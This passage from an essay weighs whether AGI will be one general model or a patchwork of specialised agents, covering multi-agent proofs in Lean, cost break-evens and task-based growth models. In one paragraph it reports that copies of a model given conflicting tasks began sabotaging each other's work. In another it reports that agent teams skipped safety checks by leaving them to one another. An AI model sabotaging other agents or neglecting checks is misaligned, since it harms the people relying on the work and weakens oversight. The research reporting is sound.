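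The network might also hire people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if people did only narrow or physical tasks while the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. But a network that hired a million builders and nurses might meet this weaker definition while leaving a lot of work unautomated.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a patchwork of AI agents would count as general if it routinely solved tasks that none of its members could solve alone, across enough kinds of mental work to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They don't give a number for the threshold. They suggest watching the complexity of the hardest tasks that groups of agents solve, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents are forming.

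This criterion is stricter than mass automation requires. Thousands of specialised systems might cover most paid work without ever communicating, but they wouldn't meet the criterion because each task would be within the abilities of one of them. Collaboration would increase the range of work they could cover only where a job is too big or too varied for any single specialist.

### What gets lost at each handover

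Suppose a job goes through ten handovers between agents, and each handover preserves everything important 98 percent of the time. If nobody catches the failures, the chance that the job comes through intact is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. After fifty handovers, it is about 36 percent. If a check at every handover catches and repairs nine failures in ten, each handover becomes 99.8 percent reliable, and the chance that the job survives ten of them intact rises to about 98 percent.

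The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that any one of them spoils the job. It also applies to a single agent working through ten steps, so it is an argument against teams only if handovers cause failures that an agent working alone would avoid.

There is some evidence that groups of AI agents make worse decisions when the relevant facts are divided among them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were right about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models only 17 to 36 percent. Groups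 of people make the same mistake, since they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Tomašev and colleagues count fast communication as an advantage of AI agents over human organisations, but speed doesn't help if an agent doesn't realise that what it knows is important.

Agents working in a team can also neglect safety checks because each leaves them to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks, and examined whether the agents tested their work, discovered harm and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than ordinary teams. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to about 4 points, which suggests that most of it came from agents leaving the checking to one another. Putting one agent in charge of safety largely restored the habits of a single agent, and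 combining this with a written safety document was the most reliable fix.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) examines four simulated settings in which users share resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This suggests that a patchwork of agents with different owners could have the same problem, because many of them would compete for the same resources.

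Agents with different owners may also receive incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

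### Two very large proofs

In 2026, two teams of agents completed projects with far more than ten handovers. Each project converted a human-written proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days. People occasionally suggested what to work on next, but they wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

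The agents' first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that they made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could see which statements still needed proving, pick one and work on it without remembering everything else. The tree recorded the state of the project, so the agents relied much less on what they told one another.

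The agents also checked one another's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually confirmed that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. On the fourth day, one agent estimated that a result would take days, but another noticed that it depended on a much deeper theorem expected to take months.

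Lean did the most important checking. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent one in ten thousand chance of containing an undetected mistake, the whole proof would have only about a 5 percent chance of being free of mistakes. But Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so mistakes in the reasoning can't build up this way.

The other project was larger. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The proof that the list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems that the work exposed in the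 published arguments.

People were more involved in this proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, and the agents began with a blueprint of the proof. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) ("AI completes the largest mathematical proof in human history, moving a mathematician to tears") reports that the work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

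Mathematics suits teams unusually well because a proof already consists of separate statements, and the proof checker Lean can check each one. Some software is similar. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. It cost $20,000 in model use and could build the Linux operating system, a demanding test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

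Teams do worse when the parts of a task depend on one another and quality is a matter of taste. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. The games were bad whether the agents organised themselves, received set roles or worked under a chief executive agent. With older models, the agents' changes often conflicted, and much of the work never made it into the game. Some newer models avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the test, shared files and still got most of its work accepted. Much paid work, from planning a product to running a school, is more like building the game than like the proof.

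### Specialists or copies?

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were copies of one model, which Anthropic describes as a general-purpose research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The specialised part was Prove2Me, a platform designed for mathematics, and a later experiment removed it. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 copies of a newer model, one lead and 999 helpers, some general-purpose tools and a shared database. The agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens (the small chunks of text that a model produces) as the original. They had a head start, because the researchers supplied 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project. Still, the agents could manage without Prove2Me, provided they had somewhere to record who was doing what.

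Axiom Math's team of agents is harder to classify. Huxiu identifies the agents as AxiomProver, which Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* calls an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover". Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) says it takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and develops a proof. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a second-hand summary, adds that Axiom makes it by training general models further on Lean. If that's right, AxiomProver is a specialised system made from general ones, much as Drexler's later view would suggest. But its agents all specialise in the same field, unlike an economy in which one system does the accounts and a very different one designs the drugs.

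So neither proof is good evidence that a collection of different specialists can do what a general model can't. The Fermat teams were made up of copies of one broad model, so they don't refute the unity claim either. They do count against the idea that one agent has to do the whole job from start to finish. The second run used up to 28,700 hours of agent time, or more than three years for a single agent working at the same pace.

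Most agent teams worked this way even before these projects. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists products from several leading companies that run multiple copies of a model on one problem. Copies can still divide the labour. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 pieces of software, and the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. They found 266, while agents working separately on assigned sections of the code found 21. That comparison overstates the team's advantage, because the team used about four times as many tokens and could search more widely. On the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so each method found some that the other missed.

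Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, and so the same mistakes, which a more varied team might avoid. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model on the fantasy game at once, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The Gradient Institute warns that agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, and may reinforce one another's errors when they are supposed to be checking them. This is probably the best argument other than price for using a patchwork of different systems. Testing it would take a different kind of experiment, in which specialised systems from separate developers work together on jobs that no program like Lean can check.

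## When a general model beats specialised ones, and when it does not

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem were copies of one general model, as are the agents in most commercial teams. Employers will use specialised systems only where those systems do the work better or more cheaply. Whether they do varies by task and can change within months as prices fall.

### What a general model gains from breadth

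Training a model on one task can make it better at others, which researchers call transfer. Some abilities probably transfer more widely than others. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that if a system's reasoning got much worse, its mathematics, reading comprehension and planning would suffer too. The argument relies on research about people, so it is only suggestive evidence about AI.

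Moonshot AI's attempt to make its model worse at hacking comes closer to an experiment. The Chinese company released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model that anyone can download, in autumn 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Moonshot also trained a version without those cuts and compared the two on a test of exploiting real software flaws. In this test, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

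The previous model, K3, solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. The version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts solved 90.5 percent, and the released version, which had them, solved 81 percent. So about five sixths of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the most relevant training material. The most likely explanation is that ordinary coding practice, which Moonshot kept in the training, also taught the model most of what it needed for hacking.

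The test doesn't show that a model could learn to hack from scratch this way, because K3.1 Pro started from K3, which already had enough security knowledge to solve a third of the tasks. Hacking is also closely related to coding, so the result doesn't show that coding practice would make a model good at very different work, such as running a care home.

In future, training a model on one skill may do less to improve its other skills. According to *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, models improved at almost everything from 2019 to 2023, when developers trained them on broad internet text. Since then, developers have chosen data and exercises to teach particular skills. The essay argues that the skills models still lack have less in common, so they are less likely to improve together. If that's right, each new occupation might need its own training data.

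Even then, one model could receive all of that training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model that practised hundreds of kinds of task at once and improved at all of them. Separate models might have improved more on each task.

A general model also spreads its training cost over many kinds of work. If it costs $1 billion to train and does 100 billion tasks, training adds one cent to the cost of each task, however varied the tasks are. A specialised system has to recover its cost from one kind of work.

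The cost of building a specialised system matters most for rare tasks. Suppose a system cost $200,000 to build and saved 8 cents each time it did a job that comes up 1,000 times a year. It would save $80 a year and take 2,500 years to pay for itself. A general model can attempt the same job without anyone having planned for it. Economies are full of rare tasks, such as settling an odd insurance claim or finding a substitute for a discontinued machine part, and a collection of specialised systems would leave many of them to people.

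That is probably the best reason to think five thousand systems would leave gaps that one would not. But it supports only a weak version of the unity claim. A general model could handle the rare tasks while specialised systems did the common ones, which make up much of the work. The gaps would also shrink if AI made specialised systems much cheaper to build, as Drexler expects. If the system in the example cost $6 to build, it would pay for itself after 75 tasks.

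### What a specialised system gains from being narrow

A large general model holds knowledge for every kind of request, and its owner pays to run the whole model even when a job needs very little of it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a filter that sorts messages into a fixed set of categories. It cites estimates by Belcak and colleagues that serving a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computing than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak and colleagues also estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls to large models in three popular kinds of agent software. Agents often need only a short answer in a strict format, which a small model can learn to produce reliably.

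Specialised systems can also be more accurate when their developers have data that general models haven't learned from. *OraclePhys* (2026) tested models on structural engineering problems, such as finding which storey of a building governs how it responds to a load. Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, did about as well as a 30-line formula, even after seeing 32 worked examples. A model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on 4,000 examples, scored 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An even narrower system, given the building's measurements instead of a written description, matched the small model on part of the test.

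The timing of specialised training matters too. Companies usually take a finished general model and train it further on their own data, a process called fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared this with mixing the specialised data into a model's training from the start. In three fields, including written music and mathematical proofs, a mixture containing 1 to 5 percent specialised data gave better results than fine-tuning alone. The benefit was largest in fields whose data least resembles ordinary web text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters this way costs more than fine-tuning one with 3 billion, but the smaller model costs less to run, so a company that uses it enough saves money overall.

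Sometimes a company can't use an outside model. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals generally can't send patient records to one. It adds that an outside model can change between releases or disappear within months, so a hospital has to keep checking that it still works. A model on the hospital's own computers stays the same until the hospital replaces it. These are reasons to run a model locally more than reasons to specialise, because a hospital could also run a general model locally, although small specialised models need much less hardware.

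Driving shows how far automation can go with a system that does only one job. Waymo's driverless taxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. The cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and they have to react in a fraction of a second. In 2024, Waymo's researchers published a driving model called EMMA, based on Google's general model Gemini. EMMA planned routes well, and learning three driving tasks together improved its performance on all three. However, it could process only a few camera images at a time, didn't use radar or lidar, and took a lot of computing power to run.

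Waymo therefore partly supports both sides. Transfer between driving tasks helped EMMA, but the sensors and speed that driving requires favoured a system built for it. Google began the project in 2009, and investors have since put in billions of dollars. Driving could justify that expense because so many people pay for rides, but most occupations don't have that much demand.

### The no-free-lunch argument

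Goldfeder and colleagues believe that specialised systems will beat general ones. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result from the 1990s that no learning method is best for every problem.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a program has seen the answers to two yes-or-no questions and has to predict a third. For every possible set of three answers in which the third is yes, there is another with the same first two answers in which the third is no. So whatever the program predicts, it is right in exactly half of the cases. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that every learner averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems.

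This average gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those in which the past contains no information about the future. Almost all possible problems are like that. Goldblum and colleagues make the point with Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure K from Legg and Hutter's formula, applied here to data. For a random string x of n bits,

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k)

The left side is the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the string can produce it. With k = 10, the chance is at most 1 in 512. Random data therefore almost never have a pattern that allows a shorter description, but real data usually do, which is why ordinary software can compress a photograph or a spreadsheet so much.

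Goldblum and colleagues also found that real problems from very different fields share some of this structure. They took tables of data on topics like advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them into images, and gave them to neural networks built to recognise images. The tables had no visual structure, but the networks still learned to predict the right answers. The networks' preference for simple patterns was enough to help with problems their designers had never considered.

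So the theorem doesn't show that general AI would do badly at the work people pay for. Nor does it favour specialised systems, which also average 50 percent over all possible problems. A specialised system does better only if its developers know something about the problems it will face. But knowing that real problems share structure can equally favour a general learner.

Goldblum and colleagues show that one kind of neural network can learn many kinds of problem, but it doesn't follow that one trained model will be the best at all of them. A company could use the same design twice, training one copy on proteins and another on laundry.

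Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. If a developer spreads limited energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better. But paid work consists of a finite number of tasks, and transfer means that effort on one can improve performance on others. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity, so that training on one reduces performance on another (negative transfer). With equal budgets, I would expect a well-designed protein system to beat a general model on protein tasks. But a general model has a larger budget because many more customers pay for its training.

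Goldfeder and colleagues also observe that some general models already specialise internally. Kimi K3, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters. They describe this design as an acknowledgement that uniform generality has limits. They may be right about the engineering, but a customer still buys one model that does all the work. If a single system can match the specialists at both proteins and laundry by dividing itself up inside, their argument does not weaken the unity claim.

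### A break-even calculation

For most employers, the choice comes down to price. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a specialised system costs $200,000 to build and 2 cents per task to run, while an equally good general model costs 10 cents per task and nothing to build. The specialised system saves 8 cents on every task, so it recovers its building cost after

$200,000 ÷ ($0.10 − $0.02) = 2.5 million tasks

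A large bank that checks 10 million documents a year should build a specialised model, while a firm that checks 50,000 should pay for the general model.

But prices are falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They compared the cheapest way to reach the same score at different dates on tests of mathematics, science and games. The rate of decline is about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

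| After one year | General model, per task | Specialised system, per task | Specialised system pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 cents | 2 cents | 2.5 million tasks |
| General model's price falls 13-fold | 0.77 cents | 2 cents | Never |
| General model's price falls 4.7-fold | 2.13 cents | 2 cents | About 157 million tasks |
| Both prices fall 13-fold | 0.77 cents | 0.15 cents | 32.5 million tasks |

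In the second row, the general model is cheaper even for a company that has already built the specialised system. If the general model's price fell steadily at that rate, it would reach 2 cents after about seven and a half months. The company would save less on each task as the months passed, so it would need to process about 6.7 million tasks by then to recover the $200,000.

The last row is a better guide if the specialised system can benefit from the same progress, for example by running on cheaper chips or starting from a newer small model. The saving on each task then shrinks along with both prices, while the building cost stays the same, so only very common tasks would justify a specialised system. If the building cost also fell 13-fold, the threshold would return to 2.5 million tasks.

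The 13-fold rate is uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. At the 3-fold rate, the general model in the example would still cost about 3 cents after a year, and the specialised system would pay for itself above roughly 18 million tasks.

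Mansuri and colleagues calculated a break-even for the real task of reading radiologists' reports on brain scans and recording whether any bleeding was recent or old. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 general model, to label 2,000 real reports, then fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, a smaller general model, on those labels. On a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, fine-tuning raised Gemma's score from 0.667 to 0.845. GPT-4o scored 0.850, a difference too small to be meaningful on a test of 100 reports from one institution.

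The fine-tuned model cost $0.00016 per report, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o. Labelling the reports and training the model cost about $6. With that $6 spread over three years, the fine-tuned model was cheaper for any hospital with more than about 900 reports a year.

The $6 does not include people's time, however. Radiologists labelled 200 reports by hand so that researchers could check the models, and somebody had to do the engineering. If that work cost $20,000, for example, the hospital would have to process about 9 million reports to recover it. The comparison also uses GPT-4o, an older model. If a newer general model were as accurate at a thirteenth of the price, it would cost $0.00018 per report, nearly as little as the specialised one. The privacy and stability of a local model would then matter much more than the savings.

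Other comparisons suggest that price often matters little. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) put the cost of 10,000 diagnoses a year at $72 with a small medical model and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no hospital would change its systems to save $56. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with a closed model priced per call, and found that price barely mattered below tens of millions of decisions. The choice depended more on whether the data could leave the building, whether someone had to be able to audit each decision, and how accurate the answers had to be. The fine-tuned model was as accurate as the closed one after training on about 4,000 labelled examples, and 1.5 percentage points more accurate after 11,274.

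The cheaper choice can also be another general model. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that GPT-5.6 Luna cost $3.29 per thousand correct answers, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.32 and was only one percentage point less accurate. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash already gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, a cheaper general model. A specialised system therefore has to beat the cheapest general model that is good enough for the job, which is much harder than beating the most famous one.

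### AlphaFold, AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Price matters less in research, where a better answer can justify almost any amount of computing. Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold. In 2020 Google DeepMind entered its second version in a blind test in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded scores around 90 as comparable to laboratory results. The company later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

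AlphaChip, another Google DeepMind system, arranges the components of a computer chip. Google has used it on several generations of its AI chips. For one of them, Trillium, the company reported that AlphaChip laid out 25 sections, with wiring 6.2 percent shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Other chip researchers have disputed how much better the method is than existing software.

Both systems are useful despite being narrow, but each automates only one step of a longer process. After AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, people who want to develop a medicine still have to find a drug that works and test it in patients. A chip also needs a design before anyone can arrange its components. Narrow tools like these have so far made researchers more productive but left them with most of their work. A general agent could also use AlphaFold like any other program, in which case the specialised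 system would extend the general one instead of competing with it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines the two approaches by putting a general language model, Gemini, in a loop that works only on problems where a computer can measure success. Someone supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically. Gemini suggests changes, the computer runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go into the next request to Gemini.

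AlphaEvolve, which uses a general model in a narrow loop, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It beat AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system designed to find such methods, which had improved on the 1969 record for grids of this size only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres, a task AlphaTensor couldn't have attempted. The improvement recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity.

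### What happened in finance and medicine

A specialised language model can do worse than a general one even in its own field. In March 2023, Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text came from the company's financial archive, which no competitor could match. BloombergGPT scored 43 percent on questions that required calculations from company reports. GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released the same month, later scored more than two thirds on the same test. Private data had helped less than general skill at reasoning with numbers. Bloomberg's archive was still valuable, but a general model can search an archive without having trained on it.

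Developers of general models have since started training them directly on finance. Maier reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.4, the highest of any model, on a test of financial analysis from scanned documents. *Exstill* found that small models could also do well at financial reasoning after being trained for it.

There is more evidence from medicine, and the results have changed over time. In 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that specialised models with just 345 million parameters, trained on doctors' notes, clearly beat general models given only instructions and examples. By 2025 this was no longer the usual result. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on text from medical practice and found no overall advantage for medical models. The best medical model, MedGemma-27B, came fourteenth.

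*LiveMedBench* (2026) tests models on recent medical cases, so that they can't have seen the answers in training. The general model GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2 percent, well ahead of every medical model. The paper still describes medical training as efficient for small models, because MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 percent, close to the 6.4 percent of the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash. I find that unconvincing, since Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4 percent.

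A fairer test of medical training is to compare the same model before and after it. *Medmarks* (2026) did this and found that medical versions usually beat the general models they came from. But newer general models can catch up. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model, narrowly overtook one of the medical models on questions with checkable answers, by 0.559 to 0.552, although the medical model kept its lead on open-ended questions, by 0.476 to 0.413. A hospital that fine-tunes a model may therefore have to repeat the work whenever a better general model comes out.

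Specialised models do better on narrow, repetitive tasks. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) tested models on assigning standard diagnosis codes to patients' accounts of their illnesses. Two medical models with 7 and 8 billion parameters beat the best general model on every measure, and their advantage was greatest for uncommon diagnoses. Running GPT-5 once over 1,514 cases cost more than $40, or nearly 3 cents a case. Much office work is more like assigning these codes than diagnosing an unfamiliar illness.

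Specialised products can also win without relying entirely on a specialised model. Mansuri and colleagues cite research in which general models beat specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks. But in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged answers to questions that had come up in patient care and ranked OpenEvidence first. OpenEvidence is a service that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. A doctor deciding on a dose wants an answer with a reliable source, and a company that serves only doctors can concentrate on providing that, whichever model it uses.

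## What happens to output when only some tasks are automated

People will probably keep doing some tasks for years, whether employers choose general or specialised models. How much output grows in the meantime depends on how much the rest of the economy needs those tasks. If AI could draft unlimited contracts but only people could negotiate deals, most of the contracts would be worthless.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones used the task-based model to show that tasks left to people can limit growth no matter how good AI becomes at everything else. They also noted that growth could explode if AI automated every task in both production and research.

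An earlier version of the weak-link idea is the "O-ring" model of economic development, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. In this model, one badly done step can ruin a whole product. It was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle.

### A worked example

Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks, with the same number of people working on each. Let yᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done, measured so that every yᵢ is 1 before AI arrives. Total output is

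Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1, so

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/yᵢ)

The same formula gives a driver's average speed over a route of equal stretches. If the driver could cover half the route instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so the average speed would only double.

Now suppose AI does a share s of the tasks in unlimited quantity. For those tasks, 1/yᵢ falls to zero. What happens to the other tasks depends on the people AI has replaced:

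- If they stay where they are and produce nothing more of value, yᵢ is still 1 for each remaining task. The average of 1/yᵢ across all tasks is then 1 − s, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).
- If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers. For a share 1 − s of the tasks, 1/yᵢ is now 1 − s, so the average is (1 − s)² and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)².

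For other values of σ below 1, the factor is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if workers stay, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they move. The table includes σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti (2026) prefer in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
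| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

In every column, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks automated multiplies output by as much as automating the first 90 percent did. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which is the main theoretical support for the breadth claim.

The factors describe changes in the level of output, so they raise growth only while automation is spreading. If AI took 20 years to reach 90 percent of tasks, with σ = 0.5 and workers staying in their current tasks, growth would be about 12 percentage points a year higher for those 20 years and then return to normal.

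Output here depends only on the share of tasks automated, whether one AI system does them or thousands. But with σ = 0.5, if specialised systems automated 90 percent of tasks and left the rarest to people, while a general model could automate 99 percent, the economy would be at least ten times richer with the general model. The rarest tasks therefore strengthen the case for a general system more than their number suggests. However, this argument relies on those tasks being essential, as the formula assumes all tasks are. Many rare tasks are probably closer to what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which an economy can do without.

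### What unlimited software would add

If σ were 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Experience with computers suggests that σ is below 1. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a pocket device now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, while US income per person has kept growing at roughly 2 percent a year. Computers' share of income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent in recent years. Computing power became so cheap that businesses spend a smaller share of their money on it despite using far more.

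Jones calculates that unlimited software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer. Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy, so if σ = 0.5 and workers stay in their current jobs, output rises by a factor of 1/0.98. The gain is 0.7 percent with σ = 0.3 and 6 percent with σ = 0.75. If the programmers and other resources used to make software moved to other work, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4 percent.

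Jones's figure covers only the tasks that software does today. Unlimited software might also do the work of accountants and lawyers, which would make s much larger. Jones and Tonetti therefore also consider the case in which AI does all cognitive work in unlimited quantity. They assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP, and with σ = 0.3 the formula gives a gain of about 19 percent (the paper's figure is 18).

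That estimate assumes every office worker stays idle. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that the remaining manual and face-to-face jobs make up another third of GDP. If all the office workers moved into those jobs, the number of people doing them would double, and the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. Retraining a tax lawyer as an electrician takes time, so the actual gain would probably start near 19 percent and rise.

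Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a more recent calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP again rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result with σ = 0.2. The lower σ offsets Jones's larger estimate of what AI could replace.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use US data to estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, firms use either people or machines for each task, whichever costs less. Productivity can rise because machines or people get better at a task, or for other reasons such as better products.

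Official statistics cover output, labour and capital, but not which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry had needed throughout the period, such as fitting windshields in a car factory, and to estimate how automated each one was at various dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

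Jones and Tonetti found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so at first it saves almost nothing. Most of the benefit comes later, as the machine improves faster than a worker would and the task gets cheaper.

They then calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines could already thresh grain by 1950, for example, and making threshing cheaper would have done little for an economy in which people still did most other things by hand.

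The 87 percent figure depends heavily on the paper's assumptions. It falls to 57 percent with σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ = 0.5, meaning that productivity would have shrunk. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, but the paper doesn't give the lost growth for that case. The results have also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributes about half of past growth to automation. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) puts machines' advantage at 5 points or more, while the 29 March version, which Jones and Tonetti label preliminary, puts it at 3 or more across the industries it covers.

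The model for the future adds a loop in which automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and the research improves machines enough for firms to automate more. It is run at two speeds.

At the slower speed, machines keep improving at the pace they have across American business, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

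At the faster speed, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Income can't actually become infinite, so something the model leaves out, such as limited land or energy, would have to slow growth before then.

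Even at the faster speed, growth doesn't explode if people must always do some essential tasks. If people keep 5 percent of tasks, σ = 0.3 and no workers switch tasks, unlimited output of the other 95 percent would make the economy 3.6 times as large. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for at least several decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. At the slower speed, though, such tasks make no visible difference to growth for about 75 years.

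### Objections to the slow forecast

No one has settled the value of σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. A review of many such studies supports an average of 0.3, while two recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits on σ because firms can automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look like closer substitutes than the tasks are.

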